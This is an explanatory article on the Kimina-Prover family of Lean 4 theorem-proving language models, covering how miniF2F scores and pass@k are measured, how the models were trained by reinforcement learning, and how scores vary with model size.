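# Kimina-Prover: how it reasons towards Lean proofs, and its results on miniF2F

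## What is Kimina-Prover, and what does a miniF2F score measure?

Kimina-Prover is a family of language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Numina, a non-profit headquartered in France that works on AI for mathematics, built it with the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi chatbot. Zhengying Liu of Moonshot AI led the project, according to *Speaker Details*, a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology page for one of Liu's talks.

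The paper on the first model, *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), has about forty authors, with Haiming Wang and Mert Ünsal at the head of the list. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Before it gives a proof, the model reasons at length in a mixture of ordinary mathematics and Lean snippets. The releases came in three steps:

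- April 2025: the preview. Alongside the paper, Numina & Kimi Team's *Kimina-Prover Preview*, the project's code page, offered two smaller models distilled from the large one (that is, trained on its outputs).
- 10 July 2025: Kimina-Prover-72B, the full release. AI-MO's *Kimina Prover*, Numina's model collection on the Hugging Face site, also has distilled models of 8 and 1.7 billion parameters from that day.
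- 14 August 2025: an open, simplified version of the training pipeline, which Numina's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025) presents together with two models of 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters.

The team reported each release's score on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad mathematics problems stated in formal language. The preview scored 80.7%. How impressive this is depends on what counts as a proof, which problems are in the set, and how many attempts the model had.

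### Statements, tactics and checked proofs

One miniF2F problem concerns an arithmetic sequence whose 7th term is 30 and whose 11th term is 60, and asks for the 21st term. In Lean, the statement and a complete proof take two lines:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_354 (a d : ℝ) (h₀ : a + 6 * d = 30) (h₁ : a + 10 * d = 60) : a + 20 * d = 135 := by
  linarith
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two real numbers, the first term `a` and the common difference `d`, and then two hypotheses, `h₀` and `h₁`. The claim that the 21st term is 135 follows the last free-standing colon, and `:= by` opens the proof. The second line is the proof. It is a single tactic, a command that carries out or automates a step.

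Lean tracks a proof state, meaning the facts available so far and the goals still open. Each tactic changes that state. Here `linarith`, which handles linear arithmetic, looks for multiples of the hypotheses that add up to the claim. Adding −5/2 times the first equation to 7/2 times the second gives the claim, so the goal closes and Lean accepts the proof. If a tactic fails or a goal stays open at the end, Lean reports an error and the attempt gets no credit.

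Most problems need more than the name of a tactic. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, discusses the problem of proving that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. Lean's tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, `nlinarith`, cannot prove this unaided. An early language model proved it by giving `nlinarith` a few extra facts, including that (a − b)² is never negative. Much of the skill lies in choosing such facts, after which Lean's automation does the routine algebra.

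When Lean accepts a proof, it verifies the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of each miniF2F problem and found that over half of the pairs did not fully match.

### The 244 problems

Zheng and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which people could compare provers across different proof languages. They took the name from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) "formal-to-formal", with both the problem and the proof in formal language. (Stanislas Polu, one of the three, is also among the authors of the Kimina-Prover paper.) They formalized 488 statements by hand and split them evenly into a validation set and a test set. The test set contains:

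| Source | Test problems |
|---|---|
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | 15 |
| AMC (the American Mathematics Competitions, which lead to AIME) | 45 |
| MATH, a dataset of school competition exercises: algebra | 70 |
| MATH: number theory | 60 |
| Custom problems in algebra, number theory and induction | 34 |

Most miniF2F problems are relatively easy, so a system that proved everything except the IMO and AIME problems would score 85.7%. Geometry and combinatorics are scarce because most proof languages had little support for them in 2021. A simple search that tried a fixed list of tactics, without a language model, solved 44 of the 244 test problems, or 18%. The first language model tested on the set in Lean solved 24.6% with one attempt per problem.

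The formal versions also include the answers. Where contestants must find all numbers with some property, the Lean statement names those numbers, and the prover only has to prove that they are right. Zheng and colleagues concede that this is sometimes much easier. A miniF2F score on IMO problems therefore does not translate into points at the olympiad.

The original problems used an older version of Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a manual conversion to Lean 4, from which the Kimina team took its test set. In the *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread*, about the July release, Bailey (2025) confirmed that the team was still using this version, with some further corrections.

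### Counting attempts

Language models generate text by random sampling, so a model can fail on a problem and then prove it on the next try. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is a correct proof. The preview's best score was 80.74% at k = 8,192, or 197 of 244 problems. Each problem counts for 0.41 percentage points, so a half-point gap between two systems is about one problem.

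The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. If a model has probability p of proving a given problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model proves once in a thousand tries has about a 3% chance of being counted as solved with 32 attempts, and a 99.97% chance with 8,192. A score at k = 1 therefore measures how reliably the model proves problems, but as k grows very large, the score comes to measure how many it can prove at all.

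Some published scores do not correspond to a whole number of problems, usually because the researchers averaged over repeated runs or estimated pass@k from more than k attempts per problem. If c of n attempts on a problem are correct, its pass@k estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

### Tree search and whole proofs

The meaning of "attempt" can be unclear because provers work in two different ways. In tree search, the model proposes several next tactics, Lean runs them, and a search algorithm selects which partial proofs to extend. In whole-proof generation, the model writes the complete proof in one output, and Lean checks it only at the end.

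BFS-Prover, a system from ByteDance, uses tree search. It keeps a queue of partial proofs and always extends the one with the highest score (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025, *BFS-Prover*). The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics so far, divided by L^α, where L is the number of tactics and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Without the division, long proofs would score poorly because each further tactic lowers the sum. A tactic that causes an error ends its branch, and the search continues elsewhere.

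The advantage of tree search is that the model receives the true proof state before every step. A whole-proof model has to predict what each tactic will have done. Xin, Ren and colleagues point out that errors compound, since one wrong prediction about the state can invalidate the steps that follow. Their own system combined the two approaches. It wrote whole proofs, cut a failed one at the first error, and resumed from there with Lean's description of the state. With this search it reached 63.5% on miniF2F, against 60.2% for whole proofs alone. Whole-proof generation, however, is simpler to run and needs far less communication between the model and Lean. The Kimina preview uses only whole-proof generation. It got no feedback from Lean while writing, and its only substitute was more room to reason, with up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, compared with 2,048 in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*.

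### Why equal k is not equal cost

For tree search, researchers usually write the budget as the number of separate searches, times the tactics proposed at each expansion, times the maximum number of expansions. BFS-Prover's main result used 2,048 × 2 × 600, or up to 2.46 million model calls per problem, compared with Kimina-Prover's 8,192 attempts. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one BFS-Prover call yields a single tactic from a 7-billion-parameter model, while one Kimina-Prover attempt can be a long text from a model ten times the size. If every tactic ran to 50 tokens, BFS-Prover's budget would come to about 120 million tokens per problem. Kimina-Prover's ceiling is about 260 million tokens, each requiring roughly ten times as much compute. This crude comparison ignores the compute needed to read the proof state at every call, and real runs stop well before the ceiling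 on problems they solve early. Still, it suggests that Kimina-Prover may well have used more compute despite its much smaller count.

Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide to compute. Weeks after the Kimina preview, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported 88.9% at the same k of 8,192 in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, with a model of 671 billion parameters. That model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so it may have needed less compute per token than Kimina-Prover.

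Members of the Lean community argued about this in April 2025, in the thread *Kimina Prover Preview*, which team member Baksys (2025) had opened for the release. Ünsal had posted a pass@192 result on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, asked what the figure meant. Ünsal had first made 64 attempts per problem and solved 9 problems, then made 128 more and solved 10, and reported the total of 192 attempts.

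Buzzard did not care how many attempts a system needed, only whether it proved the theorem. Mario Carneiro, a developer of Lean's mathematical library, objected that this standard would reward brute force and "billions of dollars", and that even a random number generator could prove theorems by it. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine theorem proving, considered k a rough but "really imperfect" measure of computing effort, for three reasons: a tree search may be scored as pass@1 even though it calls the model at every branch, a large model may use more compute despite a low k, and so may a model that thinks before it answers. Rute preferred the product notation, but noted that some models use much more compute per call than others.

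Buzzard then turned to scaling, and said that working mathematicians care about how long a proof the system can find, which papers seldom report. Carneiro answered that money and time are how one measures scaling. Carneiro argued that every proposed method needs exponentially more effort as proofs get longer. A better algorithm lowers the base of the exponential, and a larger budget only obscures whether that has happened. Carneiro wanted results reported in arithmetic operations, and wanted to know what consumer hardware could do in a bounded time.

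Carneiro's position seems stronger when the aim is to compare methods. Buzzard's criterion suits finding out whether a system can find a proof at all, which pass@8192 comes close to measuring. Researchers have not agreed on a common unit since. *MathAdv* (2026), an evaluation of theorem provers, counts search steps for tree-search systems and attempts for whole-proof models, and gives agents a single attempt with limits on time and steps.

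### The field in early 2025

Tree search held the record when the Kimina preview appeared. Ren and colleagues collected the leading results on the test set:

| System | Method | Parameters | Budget per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | whole proof | 7 billion | 25,600 | 64.7% |
| STP | whole proof | 7 billion | 25,600 | 67.6% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | tree search | 7 billion | 256 × 32 × 600 | 65.9% |
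| HunyuanProver v16 | tree search | 7 billion | 600 × 8 × 400 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | tree search | 7 billion | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 70.83% ± 0.89 |

All five models are small. For tree search, there was a practical reason to use a small model. Xin, Xi and colleagues note that a larger one runs more slowly, so the search covers fewer partial proofs in the same time.

*Kimina-Prover Preview* reports BFS-Prover's score as 72.95% in its text and 70.8% in its table. Both are genuine results, and the lower one is for the fixed budget shown above. For the higher one, Xin, Xi and colleagues ran the search with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 and counted the 178 problems solved under at least one of these settings. Kimina-Prover solved 197 problems, 19 more than that and about 24 more than the fixed-budget average, so it leads on either figure.

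More search of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. BFS-Prover's score rose from 64.98% to 70.83% as the number of passes grew from 64 to 2,048, or about 1.2 points for each doubling. At that rate, reaching 80.74% would have taken eight or nine more doublings, which is several hundred times as many passes.

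## How was the model trained to reason its way to a Lean proof?

The Kimina team wanted a model that could try ideas and abandon them, as a tree search does, but within a single piece of text. *Towards Large Formal Reasoning Models with Reinforcement Learning*, an April 2025 slide deck by Numina co-founder Jia Li, calls this flattening the search into one chain of thought. By exploring in writing before it committed to a proof, the model might get the strong results of tree search at the speed of whole-proof generation.

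### The problem set

Reinforcement learning needs many problems, but they don't have to come with solutions because Lean can check the model's proofs. According to *Kimina-Prover Preview*, the team started from NuminaMath 1.5, Numina's collection of mathematics problems in ordinary language, and left out geometry and combinatorics, which are also scarce in miniF2F. About 100,000 of the formal statements came from autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into Lean, and human annotators supplied about 10,000 more. The team resampled the two groups to equal weight, so each human-written statement came up about ten times as often as each automatic one.

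The translator was a separate model with 7 billion parameters, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B. It was hard to train because no program can tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. The team combined two imperfect checks. Lean tested whether the statement compiled, which catches syntax and type errors but not errors of meaning, and a language model judged whether the translation was faithful. About 90% of the final autoformalizer's statements compiled and 66% counted as correct, so roughly three in ten of those that compiled were wrong.

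Some wrong translations are false statements. For example, if a problem asks for a proof that n² ≥ 1 for every positive whole number n, and the translation omits "positive", then n = 0 is a counterexample and every attempt to prove the statement will fail. To find such cases, the team had a prover try to prove the negation of each statement, and removed the statement if the prover succeeded. This filter doesn't remove true statements, because Lean checks each proof of a negation. However, it misses false statements that the prover cannot refute, and it cannot detect true statements that differ from the original problem. Those true statements do less harm, because proving them is still practice in writing Lean.

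Numina published a set of about 100,000 formal statements in July 2025. Bailey (2025), in *Discussion of NuminaMath-LEAN*, acknowledged that around 2,000 of the set's human-written proofs had gaps. Both the set and the prover use Lean 4.15, which was the current version when the collection began. In the *Kimina Prover Preview* thread, Baksys said the team had seen little loss of performance with newer versions of Lean's mathematical library.

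### The formal reasoning pattern

Kimina-Prover outputs a thinking block, set off by markers, followed by a complete Lean proof. The thinking block mixes informal mathematics with Lean snippets, which should contain most of the final proof. The team calls this the formal reasoning pattern.

*Kimina-Prover Preview* illustrates it with `mathd_algebra_354`, the arithmetic-sequence problem from the previous section. First comes an informal solution. The 7th term is 30 and the 11th is 60, so four steps of the sequence add 30, and the common difference d is 7.5. The first term a is then 30 − 6 × 7.5 = −15, and the 21st is −15 + 20 × 7.5 = 135. Next, the model expresses the steps as Lean snippets, and finally it assembles the proof. Written out in Lean, the same argument could look like this:

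```
  have h₂ : d = 15 / 2 := by linarith
  have h₃ : a = -15 := by linarith
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states and proves an intermediate fact that later lines can use. This problem does not need `have` lines, but on harder problems the informal solution suggests which intermediate facts to prove.

The `have` style also suits a model that has no access to Lean's proof state. Thomas Zhu, a participant in the *Kimina Prover Preview* thread who was not on the team, guessed that this is because the goal after a `have` is exactly what the model has just written, so it can finish with a tactic such as `linarith` that either closes the goal or fails. The result of a tactic like `simp`, which rewrites the goal into a simpler form, is hard to predict. Zhengying Liu said that the style emerged by itself in training, but that the first fine-tuning used human-annotated data, from which the model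 had probably learned how people write proofs.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, and a general-purpose model would not normally write in this format. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 20,000 examples of the format.

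The team also mixed in informal mathematical reasoning, with no Lean in it, from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI had released in January 2025. According to Li, this was meant to improve how well the model re-examines its own steps during reinforcement learning. Without some tendency to notice a mistake and try another route, the model would have done little searching within its reasoning.

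### The reinforcement-learning loop

In each iteration, the model made 8 attempts, or rollouts, at each of 1,000 problems, and Lean checked all 8,000 final proofs. An attempt could run to several thousand tokens, but it earned only a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Baksys confirmed this when Eric Wieser asked in the *Kimina Prover Preview* thread whether the team discarded Lean's error messages, even the line number of the error. Later versions do use the error messages.

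To turn these rewards into an update of the model, the team used the method of Kimi k1.5. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, define a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = E[ ( r − τ log Z − τ log( π_θ(y, z | x) / π_i(y, z | x) ) )² ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the problem, z the thinking block and y the final proof.
- r is the reward, 1 or 0.
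- π_i(y, z | x) is the probability that the model gave to this output at the start of iteration i, and π_θ(y, z | x) is the probability under the updated model with parameters θ.
- τ is a positive constant that controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.
- Z is a normalizing factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- E is the average over problems and over attempts sampled from π_i.

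The formula comes from balancing reward against staying close to the old model. For a given τ, the ideal model multiplies the old probability of each output by exp(r/τ) and divides by Z. This raises the probability of a successful output relative to a failed one by a factor of exp(1/τ). For the ideal model, the expression inside the outer brackets is zero for every output. The loss squares this expression, so deviations from zero in either direction increase the loss.

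*Kimina-Prover Preview* prints the formula without a square, which is almost certainly a misprint. Without the square, the reward would have no influence on training. The attempts come from the old model, so the average of r doesn't depend on θ. The only term left to minimize would measure the distance between the new model and the old one, which is smallest when the model doesn't change.

In practice, Du and colleagues replace τ log Z with the mean reward of the attempts at the same problem. The two are close when τ is large. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, while τ log Z is about 0.50 for τ = 1 and about 0.39 for τ = 10. With the mean as the baseline, each successful attempt has a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each failed one has a weight of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training raises the probability of the successful attempts and lowers that of the failed ones, in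 proportion to these weights. A second term in the update pulls the model back as it moves away from π_i.

The weights depend on how hard the problem is for the current model. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its weight is +0.875, and if seven succeed, each has a weight of +0.125. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem doesn't help train the model towards better proofs.

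Training gives every token in an attempt the same weight, including those spent on ideas that the model later dropped. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage over the many reinforcement-learning methods that train a second model, a value function, to estimate how promising each intermediate step is. A value function would give a wrong turn a low score even if the attempt recovered from it. Rewarding only the final result reinforces both the wrong turn and the recovery when an attempt succeeds, so the model can learn to explore and correct itself. The drawback is that this also rewards useless steps in successful attempts.

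### Preventing format collapse

The reward depends only on the final proof, so a model could earn it even if its thinking block had nothing to do with the proof. The team called the loss of the reasoning pattern during training "format collapse" and took two precautions against it.

A filter on the attempts required the thinking block to contain Lean snippets that covered at least 60% of the final code. The model can change some of the code when it assembles the proof, but it cannot skip the formal part of its thinking and write the proof from scratch at the end.

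The team also discarded half of the failed attempts at random. A plausible reason is that failures give less guidance than successes. Making a failed output less likely does not determine what becomes more likely instead, and the probability may shift to outputs that follow no format. In the example above, the three successes have a total weight of +1.875 and the five failures −1.875. If the baseline stays the same, dropping half of the failures brings their total to about −0.94 on average, so training imitates successes more than it avoids failures.

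By August 2025 the checks had become stricter. In its description of a simplified version of the pipeline, Numina says the full system also requires exactly one thinking block and one code block, limits comments, forbids repetitive lines of reasoning, and penalizes unnecessary length. The last two rules address problems that users had found in the preview.

### Longer outputs and higher scores

During reinforcement learning, the model's average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to more than 10,000, while its pass@32 on miniF2F rose from 61.8% to nearly 69%, a gain of about 17 of the 244 problems. Li describes this rise as more volatile than the corresponding trend in informal mathematics, though successful in the end, and presents it as evidence that the model performs better as it learns to reason at greater length.

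Kimina-Prover's reasoning grew longer and its accuracy rose during training, but this is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because training changed much else about the model. The model may have learned which tactics work on which goals, or which names Lean's library uses, which would raise the score at any length. A better test would limit one trained model's thinking to different lengths on the same problems.

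Average length can also grow for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. If one attempt in ten got stuck repeating itself up to the 32,000-token limit, those attempts alone would add 3,200 tokens to the average. Numina also noticed that GRPO, the widely used reinforcement-learning method that the August pipeline builds on, made outputs artificially long, especially incorrect ones. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long failure is penalized less per token than a short one. The team switched to a variant without this bias, and outputs still grew longer as the score improved. The loss from Kimi k1.5 has no such division, so this bias probably doesn't explain the preview's growth. The August result makes it more likely that some of the extra length was useful, but doesn't show how much.

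Du and colleagues had seen outputs lengthen in Kimi k1.5 as well, and called it overthinking. They added a reward that favoured the shorter of several correct answers and further penalised long wrong ones. *Kimina-Prover Preview* mentions no such measure. Long reasoning makes sense for a model that has to get the whole proof right without help. In the July thread that Bailey opened, the user GasStationManager argued that a prover with access to Lean should reason more briefly, because it would then get feedback sooner and more often.

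### Redundant steps, enumeration and loops

Members of the Lean community read the released proofs within days. Kevin Buzzard had expected proofs of about five lines and was impressed by one of more than a hundred, for a 1983 AIME problem about logarithms. Michael Stoll found the same proof annoying to read because so many steps were redundant. In one place, it states an equation, restates it under another name in a sub-proof, proves the restatement, and then cites it. Stoll wrote a much shorter version, and Zhu pointed out that two tactics could replace most of the remaining steps.

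In the *Kimina Prover Preview* thread, Li explained that the reward covers only correctness, and that redundant tactics raise the chance of success when the model cannot consult Lean. This fits a detail Buzzard noticed, that the proof contains the command `all_goals linarith` at a point where no goals are left. A plain `linarith` there would have caused an error and made the whole proof fail. `all_goals` applies the tactic to however many goals remain, including none, so it is safer for a model that has to guess the proof state. Li's explanation works less well for the equation stated twice, because the repetition makes success no more likely. It looks more like a harmless habit that the training did not discourage.

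A reward for correctness alone also encourages brute force. Mert Ünsal said that during reinforcement learning the model sometimes learned to enumerate cases. Asked for the smallest integer with some property, it would show that every integer up to 68 lacks the property and that 69 has it. This proof is valid and earns the same reward as one that explains why the answer is 69. Li called the reliance on computation "a headache". Ünsal noted that enumeration also makes proof length a poor guide to difficulty, since checking many cases takes many lines but little insight.

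Endless loops were the most serious problem, because a looping attempt yields no proof. When the team opened a public demo of the 72-billion-parameter preview in April, Aaron Liu tried the demo's default problem, which was to prove that a² + b² = 13 given a³ − 3ab² = 39 and b³ − 3a²b = 26. The model looped on the first run and produced an apparently correct proof on the second. Ünsal replied that the model sometimes looped or switched languages, as did other models trained with reinforcement learning. The advice was to try again or run 16 attempts at once.

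The July release still had the problem. Fred Rajasekaran asked the demo to prove that the integral of √(4 − x²) from −2 to 2, divided by 2π, equals 1. The model found the standard substitution x = 2 sin θ in its informal reasoning, but it did not attempt the substitution in Lean and instead repeated itself for about 60 pages. Bailey answered that loops are a general problem of language models and that their cause is unknown. Some of the small distilled models looped even on trivial problems, though the large model did not loop on the same prompts.

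The training method partly explains the looping. A looping attempt earns a reward of 0, like any other failure, and the team discarded half of the failures. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the weights are zero, so the reward does not discourage looping on problems that are too hard for the model. In Kimi k1.5, Du and colleagues used a system that detected repeated text, stopped the attempt early and could add a penalty. *Kimina-Prover Preview* does not mention this remedy either.

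Li described a related weakness in April. The model tends to check results it is unsure of, but when a statement looks wrong, the model keeps trying to prove it because training rewarded only proofs. The negation filter had removed many false statements from the problem set, but the model earned no reward for pointing out the errors in those that remained.

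## What did the preview score, and do larger models prove more?

In April 2025 the team tested the 72-billion-parameter preview on miniF2F, along with two models of 7 and 1.5 billion parameters that it had distilled from the preview. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Attempts per problem | 72B | 7B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.94 | 52.5 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 65.16 | – | – |
| 32 | 68.85 | 63.1 | 56.2 |
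| 1,024 | 77.87 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
| 8,192 | 80.74 | – | – |

A sentence in the paper made Jason Rute wonder whether the team had left the AMC, AIME and IMO problems out of the test, which would have made it much easier. Li replied in the *Kimina-Prover Preview* thread that the team had tested all 244 problems and had removed those competition problems from the training data. The team first removed training problems that shared a run of 13 words with a test problem. It then looked for matches by competition, year and number, because many AMC problems were worded differently in the training collection. When Kevin Buzzard asked about leaked proofs, Li added that many of the problems the model solved had no Lean proof anywhere online.

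The team also corrected at least five test problems with faulty formal statements, which the model had helped to find. These faults could have cost a prover tested on the uncorrected set up to five problems, or about 2 percentage points, which is much less than the preview's 19-problem lead over BFS-Prover.

### The sampling curve

Rute described the preview's scores as log-linear in the number of attempts, meaning that every doubling adds the same number of points. This is true only of the middle of the curve:

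| Attempts | Doublings | Points gained | Points per doubling | Problems per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 3 | 12.22 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 to 1,024 | 7 | 12.71 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,024 to 8,192 | 3 | 2.87 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The curve's shape reflects how hard the problems are for the model. With k attempts, a model usually solves the problems on which its chance of success per attempt is above 1/k, and usually misses those on which its chance is far below that. Doubling the attempts from k to 2k therefore mostly adds problems with a chance between 1/(2k) and 1/k. The curve is straight where each such range contains the same number of problems. For the preview, each range from 1 in 8 down to 1 in 1,024 contained between four and five problems, and those below 1 in 1,024 contained about half as many. The slope beyond 1,024 attempts is uncertain because only seven problems were added there,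 but the earlier rate would have added 13.

Rute inferred from the log-linear trend that unlimited attempts would bring the score close to 100%. This is nearly true by definition, because the model samples its text at random, so any proof short enough to fit in its output has some chance of appearing. But the preview left 47 problems unsolved. Even if the gains stopped shrinking and held at 2.3 problems per doubling of attempts, solving them all would take about 20 more doublings, or more than 8 billion attempts per problem.

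The scores from few attempts are more useful to anyone who wants to run the model. The project's code page, also called *Kimina-Prover Preview*, says the model has high sample efficiency, and the scores support this. With eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 159 problems, or four fifths of what it solved with 8,192.

### Size, method and starting model

The team claimed that its prover improved consistently with size, "a trend previously unobserved for neural theorem provers". The trend may have gone unobserved partly because few researchers had looked for it, since the leading provers of early 2025 all had about 7 billion parameters.

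In the April results, the 72B model's lead over the 7B model grows with the number of attempts, from 0.44 points (about one problem) with one attempt to 5.75 with 32 and 7.07 with 1,024. (The paper gives the largest gap as 7.87 points, which doesn't match its own table and is probably a misprint.) So the two models were about equally reliable on a single try, but the larger one had at least a small chance of solving more of the hard problems.

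It is unclear whether size caused this, because the models differ in two other ways. The team trained the 72B model by reinforcement learning, starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. It trained the smaller models by distillation, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which specialized in mathematics. The specialized starting point probably helped the small models. Distillation may have limited them, since a student that imitates its teacher's outputs rarely outperforms the teacher. In that case, the 72B model would have scored highest even if size made no difference. Distillation could also explain why the gap widens, because a student may learn the teacher's usual approaches but miss the rare ones that solve a hard problem once in a thousand tries.

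The comparison between the two small models is better evidence for an effect of size than the headline comparison with the 72B model, because the two had the same teacher, the same training method and starting models from the same series. The 7B model led by 9.9, 6.9 and 8.9 points at 1, 32 and 1,024 attempts. However, this comparison covers only the range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### The small models of July and August

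Three months later the team distilled new small models from its July release, Kimina-Prover-72B. Their scores with 32 attempts were much higher than those of the April models:

| Size | April 2025 | July and August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | – | 68.85% |
| 1.5B, later 1.7B | 56.2% | 72.95% |
| 7B, later 8B | 63.1% | 77.86% |

Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover-Distill-0.6B*, the model's page, reports that the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 168 problems. The April 72B model, which is 120 times larger, solved as many with the same number of attempts. Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B* reports that the 8B model solved 190, a score for which the April model had needed 1,024 attempts.

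The new student models had a stronger teacher, which scored 84.0% with 32 attempts. They also started from newer models, with the 1.7B prover built on Qwen3-1.7B, from the generation after Qwen2.5. The published results don't separate these effects, but together they raised scores by 15 to 17 points with almost no change in model size. Among the April models, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had added less than 13 points.

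Larger models still scored higher within the new generation. The score rose by 2.7 points per doubling of parameters from 0.6B to 1.7B, and by 2.2 points per doubling from 1.7B to 8B. All three models had the same teacher, so this comparison is stronger evidence for the effect of size than anything in the April paper.

These are scores on one benchmark, however. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Spark-Prover-X1*, compared the distilled 8B model with three other provers of 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, again with 32 attempts. On miniF2F it scored 78.3%, one problem more than its makers had reported and 2.7 points ahead of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. It fell behind the DeepSeek model on five of the other seven benchmarks:

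| Benchmark | Kimina distilled 8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| FormalMATH-Lite (school to undergraduate) | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| ExamFormal-Bench (exams and competitions) | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| ProverBench (textbook problems, some AIME) | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 11.0% | 23.0% |
| MathOlympiadBench (olympiads) | 8.1% | 8.9% |
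| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The low combinatorics score is unsurprising because the Kimina team left combinatorics out of the preview's training problems. The 0.6B model's tie with the April 72B model may likewise not hold for problems unlike those in miniF2F.

### Reinforcement learning for small models

The distilled models had learned only by imitation. In August 2025 the team used its simplified pipeline, Kimina-Prover-RL, to test how much reinforcement learning would improve these models. Numina describes the method and results in an article on Hugging Face.

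The training problems came from Numina's own collection of formal statements. The team removed problems that earlier models had solved more than half the time, duplicated the hard ones, and had Google's Gemini write variants. At each step the model received 256 prompts and made eight attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts in all. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof, as in the preview's training, but with three changes:

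- **Format reward.** The output had to consist of a thinking block followed by a block of Lean code. Otherwise the reward was 0, even for a valid proof.
- **Error correction.** When an attempt failed, the system stored it with Lean's error message and later used both as a new prompt that asked for a revised proof. Half of the prompts at each step were of this kind. The team allowed only one correction per attempt and cut long error messages, because the text would otherwise have become too long.
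- **Dr. GRPO.** This is the variant of GRPO without the length bias described in the previous section. It divides every attempt's contribution by the same constant instead of by the attempt's own length.

Numina reports results after 48 hours of training on eight H100 graphics processors, or 384 processor-hours, which is a small amount for training a language model. On miniF2F with 32 attempts, the 0.6B model rose from 68.85% to 71.30%, a gain of six problems. The 1.7B model started at 72.95%. Its new score is 76.63% (187 problems) in the article's introduction but 76.23% (186 problems) in the results table, so it gained eight or nine problems.

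Numina also tested the 1.7B model with error fixing, where each failed attempt gets one revision. This raised the distilled version from 72.95% to 75.41% and the reinforcement-trained version from 76.23% to 77.87%. That is six and four more problems solved, but error fixing can require up to twice as many outputs. For the April preview, doubling the number of attempts in this range solved four or five more problems. Numina gives no score for 64 independent attempts, so it is unclear whether the error messages helped or only the extra tries did.

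In the April comparison, only the 72B model had gone through reinforcement learning. If the 7B model had gained as much from it as the small models did in August, it would have trailed the 72B model by 2 to 3.5 points at 32 attempts, instead of 5.75. A substantial part of the gap may therefore have come from reinforcement learning rather than size.

### Other provers in two sizes

Several other groups have since released the same prover in a small and a large version. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, collected published miniF2F scores for two such pairs and added a pair of their own. With 32 attempts, the results are:

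| Prover | Smaller model | Larger model | Points per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B: 75.6% | 671B: 82.4% | 1.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B: 84.6% | 32B: 88.1% | 1.8 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B: 86.1% | 32B: 89.8% | 1.2 |

The larger model scores higher in every pair. The DeepSeek figure probably understates the effect of size, since the 671B model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. If we count only those parameters, the gain is 2.8 points per doubling.

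The Pythagoras pair comes closest to a controlled experiment. Leang and colleagues trained both models on the same 800,000 or so Lean-checked examples, in the same order from easy to hard, and then used the same reinforcement learning on both. In the last stage, each model trained on its own proofs of altered versions of known problems. Leang and colleagues had found it unstable to train the 4B model on the 32B model's proofs, so they never trained either model on the other's proofs. The 32B model led by 3.7 points with 32 attempts and by 4.5 with 1,024. The most natural explanation is that size helps, though the effect is modest for eight times as many parameters.

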